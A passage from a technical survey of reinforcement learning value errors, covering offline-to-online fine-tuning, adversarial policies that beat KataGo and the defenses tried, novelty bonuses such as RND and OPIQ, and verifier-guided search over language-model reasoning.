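These agents kept training on the offline data along with the new data. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that without the old data, CQL and IQL almost stopped succeeding at a kitchen task and never recovered. Cal-QL also got worse, then recovered but struggled to improve on its starting level. The critics fitted the new data well, but their errors on the old data grew. The paper describes a "downward spiral" in which the first new transitions lead to unfamiliar state-action pairs with very low values, and bootstrapping passes those values on to the pairs the agent is visiting.

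WSRL first collects 5,000 steps of data with the frozen offline policy, then starts training with an ordinary online algorithm that uses ten critics and layer normalization. It learned faster and reached higher scores than earlier methods, including those that kept the offline data.

Later comparisons were less uniform. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule. If the offline policy earns more than the average recorded episode, online training should preserve the policy, for example with a warm-up like WSRL's. If it earns less, online training should keep using the dataset. The rule was right in 45 of 63 settings and clearly wrong in 3. When the policy was worse than its data, resetting the networks to random weights and replaying the data often beat continuing from the trained networks, apparently because offline training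 had left little in them worth keeping.

*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a similar idea to the critic alone. It starts the online phase with a new critic, briefly trained on the offline data, to avoid the biases that build up during long offline training. *FORCE* (2026), which works with robot policies, keeps the old critic but first trains it on a small batch of the current policy's experience, still with a conservative penalty.

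A drop in performance can be temporary. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), an IQL agent's performance on Hopper fell drastically when online training began, but after a million steps it was better than at the start. Even a temporary drop is a problem if the agent controls a real robot during those steps.

de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, found drops even when agents had 5,000 warm-up transitions and kept half of each batch offline. They averaged the weights of the networks before and after online training in different proportions. On tasks where performance had dropped, the averaged networks also did badly, as if a valley lay between two good solutions. Training does not follow a straight line between the two, so this is suggestive evidence only. Their method trains the critic's values to slope toward actions that are likely in successful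 recorded episodes. It avoided the drop on all six tasks tested, and on four of them it reduced the reward lost during online training by 34% to 58% compared with the best alternative.

CQL and Cal-QL favor recorded actions over all others, which is a poor rule when many recorded attempts failed. In *RankQ* (Choi and Xu, 2026), the critic learns to rank a successful action above slightly altered versions of it, and those versions above random actions. Choi and Xu used this method to improve a robot policy in simulation, and the policy's success rate at stacking real cubes rose from 43.1% to 88.9%.

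### What a frozen network lacks

All these methods work by changing the network's weights after new experience. Once the weights are fixed, the agent can still act and see the result, but its values no longer change in response.

An agent with a fixed network may still change its behavior within an episode. If an action tips the robot over, the next observation is different, and so is the next action. A network with memory can also use earlier observations, and a Go program can revise its evaluation of a position by searching ahead with the same fixed network. But memory does not guarantee accurate values in unfamiliar situations. Ostrovski and colleagues also found the gap between active and passive agents with R2D2, whose network has memory.

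In the example from the start of this section, a frozen agent takes the action scored at 14, receives no reward and perhaps does something else for the rest of the episode. When it returns to the same state with the same memory in a later episode, the network will score the action at 14 again.

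## A frozen Go program that misjudges unfamiliar positions

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, shows the same weakness after training has ended. An opponent that plays like a beginner can beat it by steering it into positions that its value network scores as almost certain wins for KataGo. This happens even though KataGo learned from its own games instead of a fixed dataset and searches ahead before every move.

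### How KataGo evaluates a position

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one color form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. An eye is a small empty space that a group encloses. A group with two eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

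David Wu released KataGo in 2019. It has a policy network, which gives each possible next move a probability, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning. The two networks share most of their layers. To choose a move, KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations. Each visit adds one position to the tree, and the value network scores that position.

The program trained through self-play, with search choosing the moves for both sides. The policy network learned to predict the moves search favored. The value network learned to predict the winner from the results of finished games, so it did not bootstrap from its own estimates as Q-learning does. The version in the first experiments below had trained on about 57 million games. It plays like a weak professional without search and is stronger than any human with more than about 128 search visits per move.

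### Training an opponent to beat it

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This opponent started from random weights and played against KataGo, whose weights stayed frozen. The opponent learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it took KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network, which it could query without seeing the weights. It played early versions of KataGo first, then later ones, then the latest with increasing amounts of search.

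The first successful opponent exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed while stray enemy stones still kept its territory from counting. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of the games. The network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when KataGo was one move from losing by about 86. The opponent's value network, which had trained on such games, estimated the opponent's chance of winning at 98.6%, and the opponent won 98.8% of the games. A network of this kind can therefore judge these positions correctly if it is trained on similar games.

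Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule against early passing and trained another opponent, which uses what they call a cyclic attack. The opponent places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a chain that forms a closed loop. It then gradually surrounds the loop from outside and captures it, usually winning the game at once. The table shows this opponent's win rate against KataGo without the passing rule.

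| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes KataGo more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The opponent used only 600 visits, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It won despite playing Go poorly. A novice among the researchers beat it, and it ranked at about a beginner's level on a public server.

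For most of each lost game, KataGo's value network predicted a win with over 99% confidence. Often the prediction collapsed only one move before the capture. In one game an expert analyzed, KataGo could have saved its loop with moves a beginner might find at any point until move 189. A high value was reasonable before then if KataGo was going to defend the loop, but it overestimated the result KataGo would actually get because KataGo did not defend.

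### Why loops look safe

Posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggests that the network evaluates a group by something like walking along it in every direction and adding up liberties and eyes. Such a walk would end on an ordinary group but keep going around a large loop, counting the same points again, so four liberties counted three times would look like twelve. He estimates that this method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method that recognizes loops.

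Wang and colleagues found evidence that the loop itself affects KataGo's evaluation. They broke a loop by changing the color of a single stone, in a position where this hardly affected the score and left the best next moves the same. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. The test shows that the network responds to a loop that should make almost no difference there, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties repeatedly.

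Rare patterns can also cause errors when nobody is trying to exploit them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a Go network that misjudged a problem involving ishinoshita, a tactic in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures stones in return. The paper suggests such patterns may be too rare in the training data.

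### Other programs and human players

The opponent had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play above human level. These rates are low, partly because the opponent kept predicting KataGo's replies, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

A Go expert on the research team then studied the recorded games and carried out the cyclic attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several Go programs. A person can therefore learn to exploit the weakness as a general strategy, without relying on one exact sequence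 of moves.

### What search corrects

Search can correct a wrong value if it reaches a position that the network judges correctly or a finished game. If the capture is still several moves away, the positions before it may all look safe. In the basic version of the search, each step down the tree follows the move with the highest

average value + α × P × √(N − 1)/(1 + n)

The average value is taken over all positions explored below the move, from the perspective of the player whose turn it is. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and α sets how much the search explores.

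Suppose α = 1, the policy network gives the crucial move a probability of 0.0001, and the move's starting value is 0.1 below that of the favorite. The search will first try the move when 0.0001 × √N reaches about 0.1, which takes about a million visits to that position. A low policy probability can thus keep the search from trying the move that would reveal the wrong value.

Wang and colleagues tested KataGo with different amounts of search on ten positions where it had its last chance to win before losing. It chose a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000. This is better evidence that search helps than the falling win rates in the table, because the opponent's model of KataGo assumed no search and so became less accurate as KataGo searched more.

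Opponents can also learn to set deeper traps. The ten positions came from games against an earlier version of the opponent, which had trained against at most 256 visits. In a sample of its wins, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance on average. For the final version, which had trained against up to 131,072 visits, the average was 8.4 moves in wins over KataGo with 10 million visits. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits for each. It still chose a losing move every time. (Search through a language model's reasoning also depends on a learned scorer, as a later section describes.)

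### Three defenses

The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggests that KataGo might have only one or two errors, which training against the attack could remove, or so many that a new opponent could always find another. Later experiments mostly support the second possibility.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with loops. The original opponent soon won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 50 against KataGo with 32 visits. But after more training against the updated program, the opponent won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, still using loops.

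Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others:

- Seeded positions: KataGo's developers continued to add positions from known attacks to self-play, raising their share to a few tenths of a percent.
- Repeated attack and defense: over nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest opponent in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest. A new opponent then trained to beat the result.
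- A different architecture: the researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network mostly passes information between neighboring points.

They then trained new opponents against each defended program. The table shows the results with 65,536 visits per move for the defended program.

| Defended program | New opponent's win rate | Opponent's training compute as a share of the program's |
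|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | 27% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

All four opponents used cyclic attacks. The transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with tens of thousands for KataGo, which explains the last percentage. It played at about the level of the top human players. Even the original opponent, which had never played the transformer before, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. KataGo's type of network is therefore not the cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues also cite a hybrid of the two designs that was more robust to loops but still vulnerable. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) has since described this hybrid.

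The defenses did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the new opponents won 59% to 75% of games against the three defended versions of KataGo, compared with 97% for the original attack on the undefended program. Another opponent, trained from an early checkpoint against the nine-round version, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

Known attacks were easy to stop. After the developers added positions from one new cyclic attack to KataGo's training, that attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. In the nine-round experiment, the defenders trained for 282 GPU-days in total and the attackers for 5,114. But KataGo's training on one kind of loop did not carry over well to others. The later attacks varied the size and position of the loop and the shape of the group inside it. These changes make almost no difference to a human, because the right response is usually to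 capture the inner group in time.

KataGo also has weaknesses other than loops. One opponent induced it to give up two stones that it could not win back, because a rule against repeating an earlier board position blocked the recapture. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version, though it was less effective when KataGo searched more. After the developers added examples of the attack, it won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version.

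Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger KataGo networks released from May 2024 on, so the win rates they report may not apply to current versions. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because loops can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for added examples to cover.

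### How far the comparison with offline learning goes

KataGo's value network gave a high score where it had almost no data, as with the untried action that scored 14. Its weights were frozen, so losing a game did not correct the score before the next one. When KataGo could train on its losses, it learned to defend against known attacks with little compute and soon stopped losing to the same opponent.

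In offline learning, the agent finds overrated actions through its own maximization. KataGo's search also favors overrated positions, but dangerous loops arose regularly only when an opponent set them up. Although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Average playing strength is therefore a poor guide to how a program will do against an opponent that looks for its errors. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found a similar gap in a card game, where closely matched agents differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, though with only one training run per agent.

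KataGo learned from the results of its own games, but self-play did not correct the error, probably because both players used the same network. If Black has a loop that White could capture, but the network estimates Black's chance of winning at 99%, it also estimates White's at 1%. White then has no apparent reason to attack and plays elsewhere. The overestimate for Black is also an underestimate for White, and acting rarely corrects underestimates. If White never attacks the loop, Black often wins, and the result seems to confirm the wrong value.

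Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play as a cause, because playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but they did not test this in Go. Their experiments also don't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning.

Bootstrapping can't explain KataGo's errors, because its value network learned from final results, much like the Atari agents trained by regression on recorded returns. KataGo's values are chances of winning, which can't exceed 100%. They could not grow into the millions, as value estimates did on some robot tasks, so the wrong values looked normal.

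## Novelty bonuses: optimism added on purpose

Underestimates, like the one that probably kept KataGo from attacking loops in self-play, are hard to correct because the agent avoids the actions it underrates. Random moves can expose them, but slowly. If a reward requires ten particular moves in a row and each move has four options, random play needs about a million attempts on average. Many exploration methods therefore use optimism: they raise value estimates where data are scarce so that the agent goes there and learns. This creates the same kind of error that ruined the offline Hopper agent, but an exploring agent can test whether the high value is right.

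### Optimistic starting values and count bonuses

In a lookup table, the simplest way to add optimism is to start every entry above any return the agent could obtain. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) shows why this matters with an example that has one state and two actions, left and right, with rewards of 0.1 and 1. If both entries start at 0 and the agent tries left first, the entry for left rises above 0 and the agent never tries right.

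Now suppose both entries start at 2, and each update moves an entry halfway to the reward. Trying left lowers its entry to 1.05. The agent then takes right five times, until its entry falls to 1.03. It tries left once more, which lowers its entry to 0.575, and takes right from then on.

Another method adds a count bonus of β/√n to the reward, where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 at the first visit, 0.5 at the fourth and 0.1 at the hundredth. The error in an average of n random outcomes shrinks at the same rate. Pessimistic value iteration instead subtracts a penalty that shrinks at this rate.

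A count bonus can't replace optimistic starting values, because the agent receives it only after taking the action. In the example where both entries start at 0, the first try of left would give a reward of 1.1 instead of 0.1, while the value of right would stay at 0, so the bonus would strengthen the agent's mistaken preference for left.

### Why a network loses its optimism

A new network usually outputs values near 0. If rewards are never negative, that is the lowest possible value, so these initial estimates are pessimistic. Adding a constant in the final layer easily raises the outputs, but the effect doesn't last.

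Suppose this constant is 10 and the states the agent visits give no reward. Training has to lower the predictions for those states, and it can do this by lowering the constant. Because all states share the constant, this also lowers the values of states the agent has not yet visited. Rashid and colleagues trained ten networks with a constant of 3 on a few data points, and the networks' predictions differed greatly away from those points.

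Earlier sections described how shared weights can make the values of unseen actions too high. The same weights can also make those values too low, which is the error that hurts an exploring agent.

Rashid and colleagues' method, OPIQ, keeps the optimism outside the network. It replaces each Q-value with

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C/(N(s, a) + 1)ᴹ

where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and C and M are positive constants. With C = 10 and M = 2, an untried action gets an extra 10, which falls to 2.5 after one try and 0.1 after nine. Training can't erase this addition, because it depends only on the counts. The agent uses Q⁺ to choose actions and also in the maximum of its targets, so states with untried actions raise the values of the states before them. OPIQ also adds the usual count bonus to the reward.

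In a maze with a single reward at the goal, OPIQ reached the goal and none of the competing methods did, including a count bonus alone and a raised constant in the last layer. A version of OPIQ without optimism in its targets also reached the goal. It differed from the plain count-bonus agent only in using Q⁺ to choose actions, so that use of Q⁺ made the difference. Raising the constant did help considerably on a simpler task, a chain of 100 states.

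Counting becomes difficult when the agent sees images, because almost no image appears twice. Rashid and colleagues grouped similar images and counted the groups, for example by shrinking each game screen to a coarse picture. The result depends on how well the grouping reflects differences that matter.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid counting altogether. Their method, RND, uses two networks that turn an observation into a list of numbers. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent has collected. The bonus for an observation x is the squared error

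‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f is the target network and f̂ is the predictor.

Suppose the target outputs (0.3, −0.8) for a room the agent has just entered, and the predictor outputs (0.1, −0.2). The bonus is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. After some training on images of this room, the predictor might output (0.28, −0.75), and the bonus would fall to about 0.003. The target's outputs are arbitrary and only give the predictor something to learn. The method relies on networks making larger errors on inputs unlike their training data.

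In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target everywhere, and the bonus would vanish even in new places. Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose, so the predictor had not learned to copy the target everywhere.

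The agent learns two value estimates, one for game rewards and one for novelty bonuses, and adds them together. Separate estimates allow Burda and colleagues to treat the two kinds of reward differently:

- The value of game rewards stops at "game over", but the value of novelty continues into the next game. Otherwise, the agent would avoid a risky jump toward an unexplored room, because dying would cost it all future novelty. If game rewards also carried over, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.
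- Game rewards have a discount factor of 0.999 and novelty bonuses 0.99. Raising the factor for game rewards from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved scores, but raising the one for novelty as well made them worse.

### Montezuma's Revenge in 2018 and since

The best-known test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys, opens doors and avoids deadly obstacles. The first level has 24 rooms, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even with perfect play. An agent with RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. In one run, the RND agent visited all 24 rooms and once completed the level. Agents that received only the novelty bonus still found more than half of the rooms, because collecting keys and opening doors leads to new places.

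The agent almost never learned to save its keys. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works only once. To finish, the agent has to save two keys for the last room by leaving two easy doors closed, even though opening them gives an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues concluded that the bonus is enough for the agent to explore the consequences of short-term decisions, but not to coordinate decisions over a long time.

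Later methods scored far higher. *Go-Explore* (2019) keeps an archive of states it has reached, returns to them and explores from there. It averaged 43,763 points without game-specific knowledge and 666,474 with it. Its successor in *First return, then explore* (2020) beat the human world record of 1.2 million. The researchers first had to fix a bug that made the software treat the score rolling over at 1 million as a penalty of 1 million.

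Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, returned to RND without training an agent to seek its bonus. Their method, GowU, runs many copies of the game with mostly random moves. At short intervals, it picks the surviving copy with the highest score, breaking ties by RND error, and restarts the dead copies from that copy's position. Exploration failed without the RND error. A policy trained on the best routes found by the full method averaged 196,312 points without game-specific knowledge.

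Both approaches return directly to saved states, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a physical robot. Montezuma's Revenge is still hard for an agent that plays a single copy from the beginning. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns reusable skills, such as moving right and down a ladder, instead of seeking a novelty bonus. It can reach the first key with a handful of decisions rather than about 70 individual moves. After 200 million frames, it outscored the other agents in the comparison on this game but did not exceed the human score.

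### The noisy-television problem

A novelty bonus should disappear as the agent learns about a place. Suppose the bonus is the agent's error in predicting its next observation, and the environment contains a television showing random static. No amount of experience makes the next picture predictable, so the agent can earn the bonus forever by watching.

This happened without a television in Montezuma's Revenge, where Burda and colleagues tested an agent whose bonus was its error in predicting features of the next observation. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous move instead of carrying out the new one, so an agent at the edge of a room could not predict whether its next move would take it into the next room. The agent moved back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points. It did significantly worse than RND when both used the same type of policy network.

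RND avoids this trap because its predictor only has to match the target's output for the current observation, not predict the next one. That output is always the same for a given observation, so the bonus for crossing between the two rooms fades as both become familiar.

RND still has some of this problem when the observation itself contains noise, because each picture of static is a new input. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a test that included a room with a noisy television. An agent with RND spent two to four times as long in that room as SGCRL, an agent trained to reach a goal. The RND agent still usually succeeded. Its success rate, which was 90% without the television, fell by about 11% with it, compared with about 8% for SGCRL.

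*CIG* (2026) describes a harder version in which the agent controls when the noise changes. In one of its tests, the visible floor takes on new random colors whenever the agent uses the "drop" action. Ignoring everything the agent can't influence might not help here, because the agent can make the colors change even though it can't choose them.

Another remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error, not for the error itself. If the error in a new room falls from 10 to 6, the agent receives a bonus of 4, but if the error on static stays at 10, it receives nothing. Burda and colleagues thought such methods required too much computation to scale up. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that an agent with this kind of bonus achieved a useful score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

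### Subtracting novelty in offline learning

An offline agent needs to avoid the unfamiliar actions that an exploring agent seeks. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, therefore subtract the bonus. Where they subtract it matters. Taking it off the reward would have almost no effect, because rewards belong to recorded actions, for which the bonus is close to 0. They take it off the next action's value instead:

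r + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′))

In the first section's example, suppose the novelty measure b is 0 for the recorded action, valued at 10, and 6 for the untried action, valued at 14. The maximum and the target are then both 10, which is correct. If the penalty were applied to the reward instead, the target would still be 13.6.

RND performed poorly in these experiments and hardly distinguished recorded actions from random ones. Rezaeifar and colleagues instead used a variational autoencoder's error in reconstructing an action as the penalty. Their agent averaged 50.3 over 12 robot datasets, compared with 52.3 for CQL, and 42.6 over 12 robotic-hand datasets, compared with 40.3 for CQL.

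In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) found that RND could identify unfamiliar actions after all, about as well as an ensemble of 25 critics. They suspected that the earlier study had made the predictor too small to match its target even on the data. But simply adding RND to an offline agent gave poor results. They traced this to the actor, which must follow the slope of the penalty toward familiar actions. In a small test problem, the slopes were erratic and pointed the right way only near the recorded actions.

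The repair in SAC-RND changes how the random target network combines its inputs. It uses the state to scale and shift features computed from the action, instead of joining state and action into one list. With this change, the slopes in the test problem pointed toward the recorded action from everywhere. SAC-RND averaged 85.2 over 18 robot datasets, the same as the ensemble method EDAC, but needs only two critics. On AntMaze it averaged 76.6, compared with 63.0 for IQL and 83.6 for the ensemble method MSG, but its score on one medium-sized maze varied greatly between runs.

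### Novelty in language models

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply the subtraction to language models, where picking the answer with the highest reward-model score favors overrated answers. They train a predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract the predictor's error from the score.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing among 512 answers by reward alone gave 71.5% accuracy. Subtracting the predictor's error raised this to 81.1%. Predicting a random network's output, as in ordinary RND, gave at most 74.9%. On two other test sets, the error penalty alone chose better answers than the penalty and reward model combined. The reward model seems to have ranked answers poorly there, so part of the gain may come from preferring typical answers.

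Other researchers add a novelty bonus during training, so that the model keeps trying different solutions. The difficulty is deciding what counts as novel. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise bonuses based on surprising words by writing incoherent text, which is a noisy television of its own making. Recent methods limit the bonus in several ways:

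- *CDE* (2025) rewards responses that are surprising to the model itself, but caps the bonus at a fraction of the size of the task reward. If a wrong answer earns 0, its bonus is also 0.
- *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards unlikely reasoning steps, with a penalty to prevent a few extremely improbable words from dominating the bonus.
- *ExTra* (2026) compares each response with earlier ones to the same question and rewards novelty only if the answer is correct.

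The survey also describes i-MENTOR, which gives its bonus only to incorrect attempts. This encourages the model to try something new after failing. ExTra does the opposite, encouraging a variety of successful solutions. The survey leaves open whether any of these measures reliably identifies meaningful novelty in reasoning.

### Deliberate and accidental optimism

A novelty bonus and an extrapolation error can each raise a state's value by the same amount. The later effect depends on whether the agent visits the state, whether visits reduce the added value, and whether any of it remains in the network.

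| Source of the added value | Does anyone visit? | Does it shrink with visits? | Does it stay in the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus or RND | Yes | Yes | Partly, if training stops early |
| Prediction error on static | Yes, repeatedly | No | Yes |
| Overestimate in an agent still collecting data | Yes | Usually | Until new data correct it |
| Overestimate in an offline agent | Not during training | No | Yes |
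| Overestimate in a frozen network | Sometimes | No | Yes |

Accidental optimism is also a poor guide to exploration because extrapolation raises the values of some rarely tried actions and lowers those of others, whereas a count bonus raises the value of every rarely tried action.

Novelty bonuses can also leave errors in the value estimates. Suppose an agent with β = 1 has visited every state in an area 100 times, so each step there earns a bonus of about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, these bonuses add about 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 to the value of staying in the area, while a real reward of 1 that lies 100 steps away adds only 0.37. Even after 10,000 visits to each state, the bonuses add about 1. If training stops at that point, the network's value estimates for the area will still include the bonuses.

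OPIQ removes only part of this. The addition it uses to choose actions can be switched off, but the bonuses in its targets have already influenced the network's values. RND estimates the value of game rewards separately from that of novelty bonuses, but its policy trains on both. After collecting the rewards they could reliably get, Burda and colleagues' agents often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments remained rare in their experience. GowU uses novelty only to find routes through the game. Its final policy trains on game rewards alone, so no novelty bonus enters its values.

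## Value models that guide language-model reasoning and search

A novelty bonus sends an agent to states where it can test whether a high value estimate is right. Programs that search through a language model's reasoning also follow high estimates, but they usually can't test them because they don't have the correct answer. A separate network, trained on earlier solutions, scores each partial solution, and the search continues those with the highest scores. The network's weights stay fixed during the search, like those of KataGo's value network.

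### Partial solutions as states

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) describes mathematical reasoning in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the problem plus the steps written so far, and an action is the next step of text. Taking an action only adds that step to the state. A finished solution earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The value of a state is 1 if at least one continuation leads to a correct solution.

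A language model generates solution steps, and a network called a verifier scores them. An outcome value model (OVM) estimates the probability of reaching the right answer from a partial solution. It learns from finished solutions labeled by whether their final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) scores each intermediate step. Some PRMs predict whether the step is correct, and others predict whether the solution will succeed, as an OVM does.

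Programs use these scores in several ways:

- Best-of-N writes N complete solutions independently and picks the one with the highest score.
- Beam search works on several partial solutions at once. With eight of them, it might write eight possible next steps for each, score all 64 results and keep the best eight.
- Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring partial solution found so far, wherever it is in the tree.
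- Monte Carlo tree search continues partial solutions to the end and uses the average score of the finished solutions to decide where to search next.

Best-of-N selects once, among finished solutions, while beam search selects among partial solutions after every step. Beam search therefore has many more chances to select an overrated step, and it permanently discards a good partial solution the first time it ranks too low.

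### Guided search against repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates independent solutions without guidance. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct. Coverage is the right measure when a program can check every solution, as with formal proofs. Otherwise, someone still has to pick the correct solution.

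The problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. In two of the tests, the researchers left the tested level out of the training data for both the language model and the verifier. The table shows the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B.

| Tested problems | OVM, 1 sample | OVM, 32 samples | PRM, 1 sample | PRM, 32 samples |
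|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search led at one sample but trailed badly at 32. With the OVM, the deficit was 6.5 points larger on Level 4 and 8.9 points larger on Level 5 when that level was left out of training. Part of this increase may come from the language model, which also had not trained on that level and so may have proposed fewer good steps. The PRM's deficits were already very large and grew by only 1 to 2 points. Yu and colleagues suspect that the PRM did worse than the OVM because its training data had noisy and missing labels.

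Guided search can cover more problems than independent sampling with one sample but fewer with many. Suppose each independent attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success. One attempt then covers 10% of problems, and 32 attempts cover 97%. A guided search might cover 30% with a single sample, but if it discards every promising partial solution on a quarter of the problems, its coverage can't exceed 75% however many samples it uses.

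To find out where the searches failed, the researchers had the language model complete each partial solution several times, and counted a partial solution as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed OVM searches, the model proposed valid partial solutions at some step, but the search discarded them all. In the rest, there was a step at which the model proposed no valid partial solution.

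The search discards a valid partial solution when too many others score higher, either because its own score is too low or because theirs are too high. The study does not measure the two errors separately. A later paper on uncertainty by the same researchers attributes the failures to underestimates of promising candidates. This would be a different problem from the overestimates of action values that make offline agents fail, and lowering the scores of unfamiliar steps could make the underestimates worse.

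In one of their tests, the OVM's ranking did worse than nearly random selection. Instead of keeping the eight highest-scoring candidates out of 64, they drew eight at random with a slight preference for high scores. At the weakest preference they tried, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0. These draws included at least one valid candidate more often than the OVM's top eight did, by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and 11.2 on each of the left-out levels. The criterion favors variety, since one valid candidate among eight is enough. If a fifth of the candidates are valid, eight random draws include at least one about 83% of the time, while the eight highest-scoring candidates may all contain the same mistake. The test covered individual selections, so it doesn't show how much the final coverage would improve.

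### Tree search against best-of-N

Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of a single final answer, so their comparison also reflects errors in picking a solution. They used one language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with the PRM made for it, on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N with 8 solutions | 72.7% |
| Beam search | 71.9% |
| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4% |
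| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

The differences between best-of-N, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so on about 7% of problems the PRM did not select an available correct solution, even when it only had to choose among finished solutions.

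Greedy best-first search probably did so badly because it relies on comparing the scores of partial solutions of different lengths. A short solution contains few steps that could be wrong, so it may score higher than a longer one that is on the right track. The search then keeps returning to early steps and finishes fewer solutions.

Searching harder for high scores did not improve accuracy either. Beam search that kept only one partial solution was 71.6% accurate when it chose among six possible next steps and 71.2% accurate when it chose among 20. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that kept sampling next steps until the expected gain in score no longer justified sampling another. Its accuracy was at most 71.4%.

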